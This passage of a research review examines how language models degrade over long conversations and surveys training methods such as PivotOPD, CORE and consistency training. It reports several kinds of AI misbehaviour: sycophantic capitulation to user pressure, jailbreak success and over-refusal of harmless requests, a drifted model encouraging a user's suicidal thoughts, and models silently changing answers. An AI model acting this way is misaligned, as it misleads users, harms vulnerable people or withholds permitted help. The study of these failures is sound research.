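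Reinforcement learning can also combine training with context management. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to keep a short, regularly updated memory instead of the growing transcript. These models outperformed models trained on full histories, even when tested with the full history. Learning to keep only what matters may therefore also help a model when it is given the whole conversation.

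### PivotOPD and recovery from a bad action

An agent's mistake can change its surroundings as well as its transcript. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, an agent that needs an egg might pick up a tomato. If that action were deleted from the transcript, the agent would still be holding the tomato.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, used a program that computes the shortest way to finish an ALFWorld task from any position. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or the task impossible. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failures contained such a mistake, usually early.

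The researchers then replayed the 72 failures. The model succeeded in 8% of replays without help, 59% when the program corrected the first pivotal mistake, and 58% when the program left the mistake in place but chose the next two actions. In the error bounds from imitation learning, $u$ is often small here, because good play can undo many of these mistakes with little loss.

Ordinary on-policy distillation taught the model little about how to do this. It reduced failures from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. At the turns where the model had gone wrong, it unlearned the original mistake, whose median probability dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But it didn't learn to make the program's choice instead, and the probability of that choice stayed below 1% every time.

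PivotOPD adds training at these points. A larger model reviews each finished attempt, picks out turns where the student seems to have gone wrong, and suggests a better action for each. It also suggests good actions for the one or two turns after the mistake. As in MAIGO, the token probabilities come from a copy of the student, but this copy receives the flawed history, with the suggested action as a hint.

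To prevent the mistake, training uses reverse KL on the student's own reply. To teach recovery, the hinted copy writes a new reply, and the student learns to produce it without the hint, using forward KL. Forward KL matters here because the student almost never chooses the recovery action by itself. In the snowball example, when the student gives "five" a probability of 0.1%, forward KL would raise the score of "five" by 0.90, about ninety times as much as reverse KL would. PivotOPD combines both kinds of distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning.

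For the test, each version of Qwen3-8B took over immediately after one of the 72 mistakes, eight times per mistake.

| Version | Recovered replays out of 576 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 | 8.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 117 | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 264 | 45.8% |
| PivotOPD | 419 | 72.7% |

The difference between the last two rows best measures the effect of recovery training, because the standard version also lacked reinforcement learning and the larger model's advice. The effect is large and broad. PivotOPD recovered more often than the untrained model from 60 of the 72 mistakes, and no less often from the other 12.

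The effect of recovery training on overall success varied between comparisons, all of which used a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On the ALFWorld test tasks, success was 73.7% with recovery training and 72.5% with a stronger form of prevention alone. On the validation tasks used to tune the method, recovery training raised the best score by 5.4 points in ALFWorld, 21.5 in the WebShop shopping tasks and 2.4 in answering questions with a search engine. PivotOPD also raised a different model's score on real software repairs by 3.2 points, but that experiment did not use recovery training.

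The agents in ALFWorld could see at most the last five turns, so a mistake could leave the context while its effects remained in the game. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model can recover from its own actions, and provides weaker evidence about whether it resists the influence of its own earlier words.

### Conversations without a clean version

CCOPD and MAIGO's training on the last turn both need a FULL version of every training conversation. The benchmarks start from one, but for a real conversation someone would have to write it. MAIGO's training on earlier replies needs only the user's messages, but those can be incomplete on their own. If the user writes "make it shorter", a teacher that is not shown the earlier reply does not have the text it needs to shorten.

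The clean version must also reflect what the user finally decided. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which a user suggests a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accepts or rejects it. Across eight models, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the same conversation without it. The paper's training method, which gives the teacher the task as it stands after the user's decision, raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models, the largest being Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Some of this gain may not come from weaker self-conditioning, because a rejected suggestion also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in one user message.

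A summary might sometimes replace the missing FULL version. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) studies models that can listen and speak at the same time. Its teacher restarts at intervals with a summary of the conversation, while the student continues without a break. This design needs no answer key, so it could suit open-ended conversation. But any errors in the summary would also affect what the student learns.

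A teacher given the cleaned history may also discourage open correction. Its context doesn't include the earlier answer, so it will probably assign low probability to the words "I was wrong before". Training could therefore produce a model that changes its answer without telling the user, and these accuracy tests would not penalize the omission.

Related work suggests that this kind of training could make reasoning models less accurate. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full solution to each mathematics problem. All five reasoning models they trained this way became less accurate, by up to 17% in relative terms, and wrote fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often precede a correction. When Lin and colleagues let their teacher read the solution, accuracy on SHARDED mathematics also fell, from 65.9% to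 56.2%. A teacher that reads only a clean problem still has to work out the answer, so it may do less damage. CCOPD's main results don't show whether this is true for reasoning models, because the models were run with reasoning turned off.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined two methods that give the teacher extra information, such as correct answers, and found that their gains did not consistently carry over to new problems. It attributed the gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had. The second explanation is less of a problem for CCOPD and MAIGO, which aim to transfer existing single-message ability to conversations, but it does mean they are unlikely to help with problems the model cannot solve from a FULL prompt.

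Most of the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The effect of the training on safety is unknown. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model that retains a user's requirements better could also retain harmful ones, and Lin and colleagues raise a similar concern about harmful workflows. The training could also make models safer. A teacher that reads a whole harmful request may refuse it more often than a student that receives it in innocent-looking pieces, and the student would then learn to refuse as well.

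## Training for a stable persona and for resistance to pressure

RLSTA, MAIGO and CCOPD work on tasks where a checker or a clean prompt determines the right reply. Persona has no comparable standard of correctness. If a careful assistant has become flattering by the twentieth message, each of its replies may still be factually correct, so developers who want to train against the change need something else to compare the replies with. The studies below measure persona, stated positions or knowledge of the user's preferences, with task accuracy as a side check. Several train simulated people rather than assistants.

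### Drift in models that already have a trained character

Developers already give chat models a character in post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how stable that character is in three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its average internal activations. They then subtracted the average over roles from the model's activations when it answered as itself, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

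Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept all three models in their normal range. Therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them well away from it, even though the simulated users weren't trying to manipulate them.

It's less clear that the models' own replies caused this. Lu and colleagues predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position from the user's latest message alone, and they conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. That counts against self-conditioning as the main cause. But the analysis seems to have pooled all four subjects, so some of the predictive power may come from differences between subjects, such as therapy and coding. The users were also responding to what the model had just written. Replaying the same user messages with edited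 model replies would separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's replies.

Their remedy, activation capping, changes neither the weights nor the conversation text. With $h$ for the activations at one layer, $v$ for the axis and $\tau$ for a minimum position, it computes

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the model's position is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back to $\tau$; otherwise it changes nothing. On prompts that use a role to extract harmful content, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

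Models also drift when they talk to copies of themselves. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and found that each model tended to end up with its own characteristic style and content, which they call an attractor. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words.

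One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread $W_A$ of the first model's endpoints, and treat any value above 1 as separation. But with $\mu$ for the centre of each set, that ratio always equals

$$1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

so it can't fall below 1. Two completely overlapping sets with equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are lower than that. The better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar places, and that an AI judge found distinct habits. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

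When the models had no assigned side, their opinions settled at different levels but did not keep getting more extreme, so moving to a characteristic endpoint is not necessarily drift for the worse. The design can't isolate self-conditioning, because half of the text each copy reads comes from its partner. When two different models debated, GPT-4.1 nano ended on average 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Post-trained models evidently differ a lot in how easily a partner moves them, but Ko and Geiping do not compare training methods, so the reason is unknown.

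### How studies score a persona

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three scores. Let $P$ be the prompt that describes the persona, $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ the model's lines, and $J(x,y)$ the verdict of an AI judge, which is 1 if $y$ is consistent with $x$ and 0 if it isn't. The first two scores are

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

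Prompt-to-line consistency compares each line with the description. For line-to-line consistency, a line gets credit only if it doesn't conflict with any of the speaker's earlier lines. For the third score, the judge answers questions about the persona, such as whether this person likes crowds, once from the description and once from the conversation so far.

In casual conversation, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.992 on line-to-line consistency but 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, yet the judge found more than a third of its lines inconsistent with its assigned character. A model could get a perfect line-to-line score by repeating one harmless sentence.

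Line-to-line consistency also becomes a stricter test as a conversation grows, because the judge compares each new line with every earlier one. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a contradiction in 1% of comparisons, independently each time. A perfectly consistent speaker would then fail at the thirtieth line, which requires 29 comparisons, with probability $1 - 0.99^{29}$, or about 25%. Judge errors could therefore account for part of any measured decline in consistency as conversations get longer.

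Prompt-to-line consistency has the opposite weakness. A bland model can score well because vague lines don't contradict the prompt. The question-based score depends heavily on the judge, which agreed with human raters only 49.6% of the time in casual conversation, compared with 74.6% for prompt-to-line consistency.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift by asking the model about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals. They convert the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and define drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new answers. This catches gradual changes that a yes-or-no judge would miss. But it can miss drift when a model gives the same rehearsed answer to a probe question while its ordinary replies change, and it also counts reasonable changes as drift, such as a simulated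 patient feeling better after a helpful talk. Luo and Laban reduced drift without training by relabelling the conversation history so that each of the two conversing models saw its own lines marked as its own.

### Reinforcement learning for a consistent persona

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The model plays a patient, a student or a casual conversation partner, while a second model with fixed weights plays the therapist, teacher or other partner. Models without this training are poor at staying in role. A simulated patient with depression may act as if cured after a few kind words, even though the researchers reminded the models of their role at every step.

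The method is multi-turn PPO. The model writes its side of whole conversations, and a judge rewards each line separately, so the middle turns get direct feedback. Training takes the full history into account.

PPO raised prompt-to-line consistency over the untrained Llama 3.1 8B by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These gains are relative, so if they start from the untrained scores in the same study, the trained model reached roughly 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. PPO also beat SFT and KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of replies labelled good or bad. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

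This is the best evidence that on-policy training can stabilize a persona as well as improve answers. However, the test covered only 10 personas. It also used the same kind of score that the training had rewarded, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Human raters supported the result, but they rated only 10 conversations.

The result may not transfer to assistants either. A simulated patient drifts towards cheerfulness partly because post-training has made cheerfulness the model's default, and the reward trains the model away from that default. An assistant needs to keep its default character when someone pressures it to change. The study also didn't edit the model's earlier lines, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced self-conditioning or taught the model to follow its persona prompt more closely at every turn.

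### Fine-tuning on real meetings

Stability does not seem to require on-policy data. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) applied off-policy SFT to three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, using transcripts from an appeals court, a school board and a district council. The models learned to continue real discussions as particular judges or board members.

The researchers then simulated whole meetings and trained a classifier to predict the intended speaker of each line. They compared its accuracy in the first and last 10% of each meeting. The average absolute change in accuracy was 0.128 for models with only a persona prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models.

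The improvement was uneven. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons, and at least 12 reductions would occur about 12% of the time if each comparison were equally likely to go either way. Much of the gain came from the court data, where one prompted model's accuracy fell by 0.448 during the simulation while the fine-tuned version's rose by 0.127. Llama became less stable on average when the transcripts lacked tags for actions such as proposing a motion.

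The rise in accuracy shows another way a drift score can mislead. The score measures absolute change, so it counts becoming more recognizable as drift. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the fine-tuned models improve as a meeting goes on because the growing transcript looks more like their training examples. The simulation gave each model only the latest 1,024 tokens, which limited how far its own earlier words could influence it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long histories.

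### CORE and changes in the user's preferences

An assistant that never changed its mind would score well on most of these measures but be unpleasant to use. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CORE, in which the "persona" is the model's record of the user's preferences, not the assistant's character. The record is relevant to self-conditioning because the model writes it and then relies on it, so a conclusion the model draws too quickly at turn 5 influences its later replies.

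CORE stores a probability for each possible value of each preference. When a message arrives, the model estimates how relevant it is, how ambiguous it is and how much it conflicts with the record. It then chooses to *commit* the new evidence, *defer* it as relevant but unresolved, or *ignore* it. If $b_t(v)$ is the probability of value $v$ after turn $t$, and $\Delta_t(v)$ is how strongly the message supports that value, the update is

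$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\, e^{g_t \Delta_t(v)}$$

The gate $g_t$ is zero unless the model commits. For example, suppose the recorded probability of "vegetarian" is 90%, and the user mentions that everyone at work is urging them to try the steak. If that remark counts as 2 units of support for "eats meat" and the gate is fully open, the probability of "vegetarian" falls to 55%. A second such remark lowers it to 14%, although the user has never announced a change. With the gate closed, it stays at 90%.

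The researchers first trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning on labelled decisions. They then used PPO with a reward for the right decision, an accurate record, a good reply and asking for clarification when appropriate. They tested the model on their own benchmark, PERSIST, in which a user first establishes some preferences and later turns contain ambiguous hints and social pressure, such as appeals to authority or urgency.

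Drift, the average probability that the record assigns to wrong values, was 10.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 for RLPA, the best earlier personalization method tested. Resistance to blind compliance rose from 66.1 to 76.4. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. Alignment measures how well replies matched the user's preferences on a separate benchmark.

| Version | Alignment | Drift |
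|---|---|---|
| Full CORE | 82.9 | 10.1 |
| No clarifying questions | 80.1 | 13.9 |
| No reward for correct revision | 79.5 | 14.7 |
| No commit, defer or ignore decisions | 78.8 | 15.4 |

Each of these reduced versions drifted more than RLPA, so the advantage depends on the parts working together. RLPA adds only 23 milliseconds of computation per turn, but its training requires labelled decisions and a predefined list of preferences.

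CORE stayed stable while still allowing preferences to change. It accepted explicit, lasting changes immediately and waited for confirmation of tentative ones. It was weaker when the pressure came before the user had established a preference, wrongly committing 20.9% of the time, against 11.6% once there was a record to compare with. An assistant's own positions may likewise be easier to protect if something outside the current argument has fixed them.

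### Training against capitulation

Capitulation is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In its main method, BCT, the model answers a plain multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option, and use SFT to teach the model to give its original reply to the altered question. A variant called ACT instead trains the model's internal activations on the altered question to match those on the plain one.

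Like CCOPD, BCT takes its targets from a clean context. But the model writes nothing in the altered context during training, so the training is on-policy only in that the target replies come from the model itself. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, used the model's own clean reply as the better one and its reply to the altered question as the worse one. The "old data" column shows results for SFT on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

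| Avoided the wrong suggestion (%) | Untrained | Old data | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT helped every model, though the strongest had the least room to improve. Training on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo replies cut Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. That supports using a model's own replies, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much weaker model, so the difference partly reflects the quality of the replies. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), replies from the previous model generation sometimes worked as well as fresh ones or better. The DPO result also shows that using a model's own replies is not enough if the training method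 uses them badly.

Training a model to ignore jailbreak wrappers can evidently also make it refuse harmless requests that look similar. BCT reduced successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but the share of harmless requests in a similar style that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

All of this concerns a single message in which the user states an opinion once, with no earlier replies in the context. *SPINE* (2026) applied pressure for up to 25 turns and found that models gave in more often as conversations got longer, frequently while their reasoning traces still contained the right answer. A model's resistance to a single suggestion may therefore not predict how it responds to repeated pressure.

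Training on sustained pressure is at an earlier stage. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses five-turn dialogues and counts how many turns a model holds its position before it first flips. The earlier assistant replies in the training examples are synthetic and always give the same answer, because a history containing a flip would be an example of the behaviour the training is meant to remove. This is reasonable, but the model gets no practice in recovering from its own concession, and it can succeed by copying its previous answer.

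*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) introduces SMART, which comes closer to the conditions of self-conditioned drift because the history includes the model's own output, although only one reply. The model answers correctly, a user challenges the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards each reasoning step that leads to a well-founded reply.

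Penalizing capitulation directly may not be enough. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) used DPO to train counsellor models for motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that avoids arguing with a reluctant client. Using only capitulations as the rejected examples made the models neither more persistent nor more attuned to the client, while using confrontations made them less persistent. The study attributes the difference to the mistakes each model already tended to make. This fits the case for on-policy data, since a model learns little from being penalized for something it rarely does.

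### Whether consistency training protects mistakes

Rewarding consistency could teach a model to defend its errors. Suppose the model in the snowball problem wrongly says "three hours" and later has the chance to correct this to "five hours". Line-to-line consistency scores the correction 0 and the repetition 1. If a correct answer earns a further reward of 1 and consistency has weight $\lambda$, correcting the mistake earns 1 and repeating it earns $\lambda$, so correction earns more only if $\lambda$ is below 1. When there is no correctness reward, as is often the case in conversations about opinions or feelings, repetition always earns more.

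The studies above mostly avoid this reward by comparing replies with something outside the assistant history. Abdulhai and colleagues use the persona prompt, and Irpan and colleagues use the reply to a clean question, so neither method directly rewards the model for agreeing with an earlier slip. But Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes of tone or view, such as a patient's real improvement.

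The choice of training cases can cause the same problem. In BCT's training data the user always favours a wrong option, and in SMART's the user challenges an earlier reply only when it is correct. A model could do well on either by never giving way. The sycophancy test of Irpan and colleagues would not reveal this, because the user is always wrong there too. A clean reply can also be wrong, and BCT then trains the model to repeat the mistake.

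In Kumar and colleagues' work on self-correction, rewarding only correct answers already taught the model to keep its first answer. Also rewarding the model for agreeing with itself would push it further in that direction, though no experiment here measures this effect directly. CORE is evidence that training can avoid this outcome, at least for user preferences, when it includes real changes and rewards the model for accepting them.

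To test a model trained for consistency directly, researchers could plant a wrong answer in its history in half of the conversations and have the user give a good reason to change it. In the other half, the model's answer would be right and the user would merely insist that it change. A model that had learned to judge evidence would change its answer often in the first half and rarely in the second, while one that had only learned to be stubborn would rarely change it in either.

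## Reasoning models compared with non-reasoning models on long tasks

A reasoning model may not need special training to disregard its earlier answers, because it can work the problem out again before each reply. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. One of the studies below also tests bias and stated attitudes, but none tracks a persona over a long conversation.

The best result for reasoning comes from the running-sum task, in which Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the history of Qwen3 models. With reasoning turned on, the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Qwen3 models self-condition with reasoning turned off, and the two modes can run on the same weights, so training a model to reason probably doesn't remove the effect unless the model also reasons during the task.

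Reasoning makes it feasible for a model to ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again. When Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single message, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not reliably add more than six values. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. The reasoning traces the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests the models were recomputing the totals.

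That reading doesn't fit well with the turn-by-turn scoring, which gives credit only for the right change from the previous total. A model that recomputed the true total after a wrong one would get no credit. Either this experiment scored turns differently, or the models did use the previous total.

### Prompting a model to reason or check itself

Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not protect them from self-conditioned drift, even in the version with program-written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checking used so many tokens that the models filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

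Majority voting over several independent answers, with the same total number of tokens, helped Gemma 3 only slightly. On this task, extra computation seems to help mainly when each step can build on the one before.

Models trained to reason may be better at noticing and repairing a mistake within one reply. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that these models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. But the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching.

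### Two explanations for the running-sum result

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Qwen3 models resisted the influence of their earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the transcript. Removing each turn's reasoning trace before the next turn may instead have protected them, because the model then reasons about each turn independently.

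Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models that resisted and the models that didn't differed in both respects:

| | Old reasoning removed | Old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning to reason (Qwen3) | No self-conditioning | Not tested |
| Only prompted to reason (Gemma 3) | Models stopped reasoning | Self-conditioning |

The missing experiment would test one family of models in all four cells, using the same planted errors. If the trained models began to self-condition when their old reasoning stayed in the context, removing that reasoning would be helping to protect them. If they still resisted, the training would be the better explanation. The bottom-left cell is the hardest to fill because a researcher would have to make the untrained model reason at every turn, perhaps by writing the first few words of its reasoning for it.

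Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) came closest to this experiment in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent has to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching a locked one. Some messages indicate that a file's lock has changed without giving its new state, so the agent has to work out the new state from the history. They tested the same model with reasoning off, with reasoning on and earlier reasoning kept, and with reasoning on and earlier reasoning removed.

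Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3%, whether or not earlier reasoning traces stayed in the context. In episodes twice as long, the rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning when earlier traces were removed, and 1.7% when they were kept.

Keeping old reasoning traces lowered the error rate in the longer episodes. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, that removing old traces protects a reasoning model, because keeping them should then have raised the error rate. But the agent made few mistakes when it reasoned, so most of the traces it kept were presumably sound, and an experiment with flawed traces is still missing. Mouseli and Moayedi also don't compare models with and without reinforcement learning in the same format, so the training explanation remains untested.

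In a further test, the researchers picked moments when Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then made the note wrong by announcing a change that locked the file. Without reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 10 of 75 cases when it couldn't see its earlier notes and in 31 when it could. With reasoning turned on and the notes visible, it still moved the file in 21.

Reasoning reduced the influence of the outdated note, but much less completely than in the running-sum task. All 21 errors involved a file whose lock had also changed earlier, and the model apparently confused the two announcements. In a rerun, numbering the announcements reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

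### Keeping old reasoning in the context

Outside these small tasks, the effect of removing old reasoning depends heavily on the model. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for software tool use. They removed the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept each model's actions and their results.

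| Tasks solved (%) | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Differences in training may explain the pattern. Model size doesn't, since losses among the three 32-billion-parameter models ranged from none to nearly total. Qwen3's standard chat format removes old reasoning, so the Qwen3 models have probably learned to work without it. Baichuan may have responded more like the prompted Gemma models, which stopped reasoning once the history contained none, but the study doesn't establish this.

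Removing old reasoning made little difference to success on ordinary histories for Qwen3, the model family in the running-sum experiment. In one task, however, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls to reach a result with its old reasoning and 410 to reach the same result without it.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this: keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5% on the same benchmark's multi-turn tasks. The studies do conflict if that means percentage points. If it is a relative gain on a score near 34, it is between 1 and 2 points, which is within the margin of error that Li, Jia and colleagues give for this model.

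In conversations with a social goal, keeping a model's old reasoning in the context mostly went with worse results. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash, a newer model, in four settings. With its old reasoning kept, the model scored lower on average in social role-play and emotional support, and raised less money when it tried to persuade people to donate. It did slightly better at bargaining. Copying doesn't obviously explain the losses, because the model's new reasoning reused fewer phrases from earlier turns when the old reasoning was visible.

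### Where reasoning models still get lost

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 still performed worse in the SHARDED conversations of Laban and colleagues, despite being reasoning models. The SHARDED results for newer commercial models compare ways of presenting the task, not reasoning settings.

The content of the old reply probably matters more than whether a wrong answer can be recomputed, since a model could recompute the answer to a SHARDED problem once the last message has arrived, just as it can recompute a running total. In the running-sum task, the old reply is a bare number, and the instructions specify exactly which values to add. In an ordinary conversation, the old reply often fills a gap in the request with an assumption that the user never contradicts.

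In the RLSTA example, the user never ruled out the invented insurance policy, so a model that restarted the calculation could treat the policy as one of the facts. Huang and colleagues describe similar failures in SHARDED mathematics. In one, flawed reasoning carried over several turns led the model to conclude that a solvable problem was impossible.

Once a wrong assumption enters the new reasoning, the reply is likely to follow it. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B a history in which a file was locked, together with reasoning written for a nearly identical history in which the file was unlocked. The model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. The same reasoning led to 45 moves when the file was unlocked in the history too. The model's actions therefore depended mostly on the reasoning, even when the history contradicted it.

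*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem on harder questions, with some of the Qwen3 models that resisted errors in the running-sum task. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models each question with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

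| Game of 24 accuracy (%) | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |

After seeing a wrong solution, models wrote answers that were closer to it in structure than answers written without it. Stronger models were less affected. Seeing one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8% on one set of competition problems and from 88.8% to 88.1% on another.

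Labelling the solution as wrong did not generally restore accuracy. When the models correctly rejected the solution themselves, the Nemotron models recovered much or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. A model can evidently identify an error and still follow the approach that produced it.

These results differ from the running-sum result partly because the prompt made the models engage with the old solutions. The models could also borrow a method from a full solution, but not from a wrong total. Other models wrote many of the solutions in the main experiment, so it does not test self-conditioning alone. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy also declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

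Cheng and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. With one wrong solution in the context, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. Training also made the model worse at using correct solutions. Filtering earlier solutions before the model used them was often more effective, but it at least doubled the cost of running the model.

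Reasoning is also of limited use when the history is inaccurate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over planning tasks in which an agent had already entered a wrong value. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the right one, the models completed 44% of the next few items correctly, compared with 50% when the mistake was visible. The models would have had to check the plan itself to find the error, because recalculating from the false history could not reveal it.

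### Longer reasoning about irrelevant text

Reasoning models can also reason about text that is irrelevant to the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5 when the added material was a random conversation between other people and a chatbot, and to 48.0 when it was misleading text written to resemble the question.

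The random conversation also changed answers on tests of attitudes. Gemini's score on a test of the desire for self-preservation fell from 84.4 to 53.7. This is a rare sign that unrelated history can affect more than accuracy, although the model had not written that history.

As the added text became more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and got fewer answers right. Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning often makes performance worse in these conditions, but their evidence is a correlation. The similar text could separately cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. Running the same models with reasoning turned off, or with a fixed limit on its length, would test the claim more directly.

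They also tried to remove the problem through training, with an extra reward for reasoning that picks out the useful information in the prompt. The table shows average scores with a random conversation in the context.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Reward for the right answer | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
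| Qwen3-30B | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning made all three models much worse, which the researchers attribute to the models losing existing abilities. Rewarding the right answer helped two of them. The extra reward added between 0.2 and 4.9 points, but the largest model gained only about one point in total. The extra reward also requires a judge that can identify which information is useful, but in a real conversation the same earlier reply can contain both a detail the user still wants and an assumption the model should drop.

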